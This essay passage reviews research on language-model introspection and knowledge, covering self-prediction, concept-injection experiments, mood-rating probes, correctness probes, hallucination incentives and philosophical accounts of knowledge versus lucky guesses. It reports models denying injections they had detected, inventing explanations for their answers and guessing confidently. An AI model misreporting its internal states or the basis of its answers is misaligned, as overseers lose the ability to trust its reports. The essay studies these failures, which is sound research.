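A system could meet every condition in the table except the last. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations passes a threshold. Suppose their size, measured as the length of an arrow, is normally 10, and the threshold is 15. If a researcher adds a change of length 12 at right angles to the original arrow, the new length is √(10² + 12²), or about 15.6, and the message appears. The message is accurate, it depends on the change, and nobody could have inferred it from the text. Yet nothing in the system represents the activations as its own, just as a smoke alarm can go off without representing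 anything about itself. Some computer programs can obtain a description of their own stored values and act on it. Singh and colleagues want evidence that models do something similar, which accurate reports alone can't provide.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they asked what the second letter of a model's reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They trained each model on facts about its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first, and tested both on new tasks.

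| Model whose behaviour was the target | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability doesn't explain why Llama was better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to behave differently, without asking it questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

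The advantage was limited to short replies. Models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was right 76.5%. This matters because whether a model keeps its answer when challenged is part of the evidence that it believes the answer.

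Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a letter in its own reply by working out the reply internally and then picking out the letter. Similarly, you can find out whether you would say "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia by trying to answer the question. As Singh and colleagues point out, the model would then have privileged access to its internal state without representing that state as its own.

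*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared models with near twins, such as copies that started training from different random weights. A near twin is a fairer comparison because one model may predict another badly just because the two work differently. The researchers measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit its twin's.

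The researchers found no such advantage across 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result. The models understood the grammar questions, since they answered most of them correctly, but they seem to have used something other than the information that guides their own writing.

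These results are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models on thousands of examples of the models' own behaviour, while Song and colleagues did not. Before that training, Binder and colleagues' models did little better than always guessing the most common reply. Models can apparently learn some access to their own behaviour, but neither study found much evidence that they have it without such training.

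Kadavath and colleagues applied a version of this test to what models know. They trained models to predict whether they would get a question right, and compared how well models predicted themselves and one another. Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive, which is some evidence that such predictions don't only reflect how hard a question is in general.

### Noticing an injected thought

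Lindsey changed models' activations and tested whether the models could report the change. To get a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Meanwhile, Lindsey added the "dust" pattern to the model's activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word "dust", and identified the concept.

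Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the commercial Claude models, including Opus 4.1, reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. Lindsey still describes failure as the norm. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

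In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activations before that point, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended.

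Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large public models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection 53.9% of the time at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It seems to have detected that something was unusual and then made up what it was. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

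They also found that injections could make the model agree with absurd claims. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it agreed with these claims at that setting, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

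Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, but they also often reported an injection in this condition. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't distinguish an altered prompt from an injection. The models may have been detecting irregularity in general rather than changes to their activations.

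Models may still have some access to their internal states. A model might detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it, just as someone who feels ill can tell that something is wrong but may be unable to tell food poisoning from flu. However, a report that something is unusual gives very little information about what the model believes.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues concerns something closer to belief. An earlier study had given models a fact they knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, along with false evidence for another answer, such as Rome. The study used the models' activations to sort each belief into one of three groups by strength, and found that models could learn from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only two of the names, in the form in which they enter the network and without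 the surrounding text. These classifiers predicted the strength of the original belief correctly 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. The classifiers may be able to make these predictions just from how common a name is. Our imaginary model might likewise report a strong belief about Canberra only because Canberra is a well-known city.

### Questions that change the answer

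In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' numerical self-ratings with probe readings. At each turn of 100 conversations, eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers measured the same state with a probe, first over the model's previous reply and again just after the rating question.

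Where ratings and probe scores rose and fell together, the earlier probe reading explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the later one explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating typically moved the probe score by about three standard deviations, and so did asking an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Doctors face a similar problem when measuring a patient's blood pressure raises it.

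The ratings depended at least partly on the models' activations, since pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly linked to the matching probe in only 9 combinations, so a rating of happiness might have reflected interest just as much. These ratings were of moods, and confidence in a fact may behave differently. A researcher could check by comparing the 99% confidence the model stated for Canberra with its activations from before anyone asked how sure it was.

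Some internal states affect a model without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still detect at the point where the model forms its answer. Researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. But no way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

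*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states, rather than report them. Models had to repeat a fixed sentence while raising a score from a probe of their activations, without being told what the score measured. Because the text stayed the same, it gave them no clues about how to raise the score. One version used a probe for truth. Over 50 turns, four models showed only small and inconsistent effects.

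### Tracing how a report arises

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) helps explain why models often deny an injection that they have in some sense detected. A base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. The finished assistant gave no false alarms but reported only 10.8% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, the share of injections reported rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 7.3%. Training had evidently taught the model to deny having thoughts even when it had detected a change.

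In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that produce a correct report of its internal state. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". The text was always the same and only the first word of the answer counted, so the model could not infer the position from the text or from what it had already written. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When nothing was injected, they answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

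The researchers then replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. One group, called gate heads, mainly affected whether the model reported a change. One or two other heads, called router heads, mainly affected which position it named. When the gate heads received signals from an injection at one position and the router heads received signals from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position only 3% to 5% of the time.

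This makes it unlikely that an injection just pushes the model towards saying yes. A simple threshold on the size of the change doesn't explain the results either, since random changes of the same size left accuracy below chance. But a more complicated rule could still produce the results without representing the activations as the model's own. The researchers also selected the concepts that worked best, so the accuracy figures don't describe concepts in general.

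Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026) asked in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* whether researchers can recognise a grounded report without checking its content. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For instance, it learned from examples which washing machines Gregor Samsa would pick, but the training data never included how much weight he gave to noise or price. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state those weights.

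| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of stated weights with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately describe how it chose. The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, in which one model reported accurately and the other did not, and measured which internal components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 is an exact match, averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. The accurate models evidently relied more on the same information for both tasks.

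This gives researchers a way to test grounding when they can't verify a report directly. In principle, they could check whether the answer "Canberra" and the model's explanation of it depend on the same components. So far, the method has distinguished only between groups of specially trained models. A sceptic might also object that those models were describing a character, Gregor Samsa, rather than themselves.

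A model that learns to locate an injection may not be able to report anything harder, such as why it gave an answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (November 2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released copies from throughout its training. Early in training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But a probe could find the sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights, where guessing would give 11%, so some information about the location is easy to read from the activations before the network has learned anything.

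### What a self-report is worth

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own internal states for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. How much this matters depends on the research question.

A model could answer "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" by considering whether Canberra is the capital, without examining itself. Some philosophers think people answer such questions this way. If a model does too, its "yes" is about as good evidence of belief as answering "Canberra" when asked for the capital. But the two answers aren't independent evidence, because both come from considering the same fact about Australia.

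"How sure are you?" requires more access to internal states, since the answer should depend on how firmly the model holds the belief. "How do you know?" requires the most, and it matters most for justification. The model that relies on the false rule about national universities might say that it learned the capital from an encyclopedia. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it would be misreporting the basis of its answer, and its explanation would hide its reliance on the false rule, which counts against its knowing the capital. Freedman and Toni found that behaviour is a better predictor of what a model's choice depends on than the model's stated reason, which is another reason to check such explanations.

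If researchers have measured a model's error rates, they can calculate how much evidence its reports provide. Suppose they inject a concept on half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of the injections and raises a false alarm on 3% of the other trials, which is roughly the highest rate that is plausible given Lindsey's 0 false alarms in 100 trials. A "yes" then raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 87%, while a "no" lowers it only to 45%. So a model's report that it detects something can be strong evidence even if the model usually misses, though its denials can provide almost no evidence.

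The calculation applies only to reports of the same kind, made under the same conditions, as those used to measure the rates. For example, a model's success with injected words is little evidence that its account of how it learned a fact is accurate. Without outside checks, such an account can at most suggest what to test.

A model's report can be good evidence without meeting Lindsey's fourth condition. If the threshold rule were right 95% of the time, a researcher could rely on it even though it doesn't represent any state as the model's own. Whether a model represents its own states does matter for whether it introspects in the strong sense. It may also affect how accurate its reports are in unfamiliar conditions, where a simple rule is more likely to fail.

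### Whether knowing requires self-knowledge

Timothy Williamson argues, against some other philosophers, that a person can know something without knowing, or being easily able to come to know, that they know it. For example, someone who looks at a distant tree that is twenty metres tall may know that it is at least ten metres tall. But she may have no idea how inaccurate her estimates by eye can be, so she may not know that her judgement counts as knowledge.

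If Williamson is right, a model could know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still fail every test of introspection. Externalist theories have the same implication. Radford's quiz contestant, who thinks his correct answers are guesses, may be a human example. On these views, a failed introspection test is a reason to distrust what a model says about itself, but not a reason to deny that it knows the capital.

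Sellars thinks a speaker must also recognise that their reports are reliable. This doesn't require access to one's own activations. People mostly learn how well they remember faces from mistakes, such as greeting the wrong person, rather than by inspecting their brains. Similarly, a model could learn how reliably it answers questions about capitals from its test results, if someone put them in the prompt.

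## Telling knowledge from a lucky guess

Suppose a model correctly answers "Vaduz" when asked for the capital of Liechtenstein, and everyone agrees that it believes this. It could still have guessed. Liechtenstein's largest municipality, Schaan, has only slightly more people than Vaduz, and a model that had seen both names but had nothing else to go on might have picked the right one by luck. Philosophers disagree about what such a guess lacks that knowledge has, and three of their proposals suggest measurements.

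### What a lucky guess lacks

Reliabilists think a guess doesn't come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the required share of true beliefs is vague, but it can be less than 100% and must be well above 50%. If the believer inferred the belief from other beliefs, those must be justified too. So the model that infers "Canberra" from a false rule about national universities fails this requirement if it has no justification for the rule, however often the rule gives the right capital. To measure reliability, researchers can ask a model other questions that it answers by the same process and count the right answers.

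Another proposal is that knowledge must be safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, someone knows a truth only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Duncan Pritchard, who defends this view, describes luck in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have gone. According to the same encyclopedia's *Epistemic Luck*, he counts a true belief as lucky if it is false in most of the nearby worlds where the believer forms it in the same way.

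To test safety, researchers can change things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question or the random choice of tokens. They could even train ten copies of a model from different random starting weights. If four of the copies wrongly answered "Schaan", the original could easily have been wrong.

Testing one question isn't always enough to tell knowledge from a lucky guess. Pritchard imagines a man who uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13 and gets 156, unaware that the calculator is broken and shows random numbers. His belief could not have been false, since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, but it isn't knowledge. Pritchard later required that the same method also give no false answers to similar questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's arithmetic meets this requirement should therefore test it on similar problems.

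Safety may also be too strict a requirement for knowledge. In a story by Juan Comesaña, a host pays Judy to direct guests to a party down the left road. If a man called Michael turns up, Judy will give him the same directions, but the host will then move the party. You nearly came dressed as Michael but changed your mind, and Judy sends you left. Comesaña thinks you know where the party is, although you could easily have been wrong, since the host would have moved the party if you had worn the costume.

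A third proposal is that a guesser lacks good reasons. On this view, someone knows that Vaduz is the capital of Liechtenstein only if they believe it because of evidence that supports it. Researchers can ask a model for its evidence, judge whether that evidence supports the answer, and then remove or alter the evidence to see whether the answer changes.

### Which process produced the answer

Measuring reliability raises the generality problem again, since the success rate depends on how we describe the process. Here are some invented results for the model that answered "Vaduz":

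| Description of the process | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Answering geography questions | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) |
| Naming the capitals of small states | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Answering this exact prompt | 50 of 50 (100%) |

All three descriptions fit the answer "Vaduz". If justification requires a success rate of 90%, the model's belief is justified when we describe the process as answering geography questions, but not when we describe it as naming the capitals of small states.

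Each percentage measures how often the model is right under one description. More data would make all three more precise, but they would still apply to the same answer, and the added precision wouldn't show us which description to use.

Reliability can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess if the question is described very narrowly. A model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Its success rate on that exact prompt is 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false, so a lucky guess would count as perfectly reliable. If the description is as broad as "geography questions", every geography answer counts as equally justified, including answers about places that barely appear in the training text.

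Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilists cannot solve this problem. In their example, Smith looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The process she uses could be described as seeing, as recognising a tree by its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since a window pane is solid. Philosophers can always find a description that gives the verdict they want, but this explains no more than saying that a horse won a race because it was "the suitable type" of horse. Conee and Feldman ask for a general rule that picks out the right description, gives believable verdicts and does not rely on a hidden judgement about who has good evidence.

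Goldman hopes that psychology can help find the rule, and studying a model's computations might help too. If disabling part of the network spoiled the answers about Vaduz and San Marino but not those about rivers, that would be a reason to group the capitals together. However, Conee and Feldman point out that scientists classify the same event in many ways. An act of seeing, for example, is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. Similarly, some parts of a network may contribute to every sentence it writes and others only to sentences about Europe.

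James Beebe proposed a statistical rule in 2004. Roughly, we should keep dividing a class of answers as long as the division changes the success rate. Under this rule, "geography questions" is too broad a class, because the model does worse on small states. But the model may also do better on European states than on Pacific ones, and better still on those with famous castles. If we can always find another such difference, we end up with classes that contain only right answers or only wrong ones, and calling an answer reliable again adds nothing to calling it true.

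Others say that the right figure depends on the purpose, so someone who mostly asks about small states should use 70%, and someone who writes general geography quizzes should use 95%. That is good advice about when to trust the model, but it makes "the model knows that Vaduz is the capital" true for one speaker and false for another. Michael Bishop has argued that every plausible theory of knowledge faces the problem of choosing a reliability figure, so it would be no special reason to reject reliabilism. According to PhilArchive, it is still unsettled whether any of the responses succeeds.

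A better way to divide the 100 small states may be by whether the model recalls or guesses each capital. Suppose it recalls 60 of them and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of those right. It still scores 70%, but all of its recalled answers are right and only a quarter of its guesses are. Whether the model recalled or guessed "Vaduz" then matters more to the chance that the answer is right than how small Liechtenstein is. This division doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, but it requires that something different happens in the network when the model guesses.

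### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model gets such facts wrong:

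error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The proof of this claim builds on Alan Turing's idea that when many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. A base model learns to write plausible text, and plausible text about a little-known person can include a birthday.

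A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, and posttraining could teach it to do so. But nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, the model in our example scores 70 if it guesses and 60 if it answers only when it recalls the capital. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model would score 40 by guessing and still score 60 by abstaining.

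Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with confidence c then expects this score from answering:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when c, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.9, each error loses nine points.

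The scoring rule affects measurements of reliability too. If our model stopped guessing, 100% of the answers it gave about small states would be right, up from 70%, although it would have learned nothing new about the capitals. A success rate partly reflects how willing a model is to guess, so researchers should report wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal difference between names a model can recall facts about and names it can't. They asked small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

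Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. The same components responded this way across all four kinds of name. As a check, the researchers tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended, and the components for unknown names were more active on these.

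This information also affected the models' answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the component for unknown names, the smallest Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the component for known names, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The changes were about twice the usual size of the activations, so they may exaggerate how much these components matter in normal use.

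In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of its components promote replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find…", and these seem to be active by default when a user asks something. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other components that suppress them, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the suppressing components, so the model declines to say which sport he plays.

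The mechanism can fail. When the researchers asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It had apparently recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers sufficiently weakened the components that respond to familiar names, the model refused to answer.

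These results support dividing a model's answers into recall and guesses, since the model processes unfamiliar names differently and the difference affects what it does. But the results only separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. When asked for the capital of Liechtenstein, for example, a model could recognise the country's name, switch off its refusal and then guess between Vaduz and Schaan. The labels have a similar weakness, since a model may guess some facts about a name that Ferrando and colleagues counted as known, as they acknowledge.

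### Probes that predict right answers

A correctness probe is trained to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer to a question is right. If it works, it could separate recall from guessing for particular facts. But some questions are hard for every model, and a probe could succeed just by detecting those.

*Masked by Consensus* tests whether probes can predict one model's success from another model's activations. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. This could mean that the probes detect only how hard a question is. But on about 80% of the factual questions, two models were either both right or both wrong, so a probe that detected whether the other model was about to recall the answer would usually be right about the first model too.

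To separate these explanations, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations were now better in all nine comparisons. The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC on a set of trivia questions in a later analysis that included a larger model. There was no advantage in mathematics. This fits the idea that models retain different facts, whereas the same math problems tend to be hard for all of them.

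Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, raises another possibility, that the probes detect whether the model judges its answer to be correct. These judgements are usually right, so Lu looked for cases where they were wrong. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question about mathematics or film actors eight times. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model whether each was correct, and kept the pairs where it was confident about both.

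A probe for correctness should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it approves. Lu derived a direction from the activations for right and wrong answers in one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, it scored the wrong but approved answer higher 57% to 87% of the time. Lu also derived a direction for correctness that separated out the effect of approval. This second direction did worse than guessing in the other subject, while a direction for approval worked in every test.

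Lu selected these unusual cases because approval and correctness conflicted, so the results don't show how often a correctness probe misleads in ordinary use. They do suggest that such a probe may be better evidence of what a model believes than of whether it is right. That would help researchers study belief but not pick out lucky guesses, because a model may approve of a guess as firmly as of a fact it recalls.

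### Where an answer came from

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer false information about bereavement fares. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) use the case to argue that users need to know whether an answer comes from a document in the prompt or from what the model learned in training.

Researchers built examples in which a model could get the answer from only one source, either its memory or the passage it was given. They first tested whether the model could produce a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to rely on memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in. A simple probe of the model's activations then identified the source with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers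 that saw only the text scored about 0.65, so the wording revealed the source in some cases but far from all. On two other sets of questions, the probe was right 92% to 99% of the time.

Brink and colleagues found that models made more errors when they used the wrong source. Errors rose by up to about 70% when models needed to rely on memory but used an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when they needed the passage but relied on memory. But models often made mistakes even when they used the right source.

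Reading a passage and recalling a fact seem to be different processes, so this probe gives reliabilists another principled way to divide a model's answers. If a user pastes in a page from an atlas and the model takes the answer "Vaduz" from it, that answer should count towards the model's record of reading passages, even if the model is poor at recalling facts about small states.

When an answer comes from memory, the probe doesn't show which training documents it came from. Researchers with access to the training text could search it for statements that Vaduz is the capital of Liechtenstein, but finding one wouldn't show that the answer depends on it. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without that document, but this is expensive for a large model and might change nothing if thousands of other documents say the same. Researchers might do better to remove all of them, which would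 show whether the answer depends on text about the capital or is a guess from the sound of the name.

### Good causes and good reasons

Suppose researchers did all this and found that the model had learned the capital from accurate atlases. A reliabilist might count this as knowledge, but someone who thinks that knowledge requires reasons could object that the atlases caused the belief without giving the model a reason for it.

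Laurence BonJour's example of a clairvoyant called Norman supports this objection. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified because Norman cannot tell where it came from. A model that has retained "Vaduz" but nothing about its source may be in the same position.

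The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Goldman thinks people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge a new case by which of these it resembles. Seeing and remembering are on the reliable list, while Norman's power resembles telepathy, which is on the unreliable one. If this is right, people may disagree about models partly because they compare them with different things. Someone who thinks a model's recall resembles memory is more likely to say that the model knows the capital than someone who thinks it resembles a parrot's speech.

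Jack Lyons replies that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as our eyesight did. We naturally imagine that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps through a surgeon's prank. A language model's recall does come from learning, and its design might count as a kind of innate constraint. A claim that researchers wrote directly into the weights would be more like the power the surgeon implanted, even if the claim were true.

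It is also possible to have good reasons for beliefs without being reliable. Philosophers imagine people whose experiences are just like ours but are all caused by a deceiving demon. Most of their beliefs are false, yet they seem to have the same reasons as we do. Similarly, a model trained on false but consistent documents about baking might have reasons as good as those of a model trained on accurate ones. If one of its beliefs happened to be true, those reasons alone wouldn't make it knowledge.

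A document in the prompt gives the model something closer to a reason for its answer than a document in the training data does. The model can quote the line of the atlas that names Vaduz, and a researcher can change that line to "Schaan" and see whether the answer changes. When the model answers from memory, there is no such line to quote or change, but most people can't say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and we still say they know it. Sellars would also want the model to recognise how reliable it is. If it were more confident about the 60 capitals it recalls than the 40 it guesses, that would be some sign that it does.
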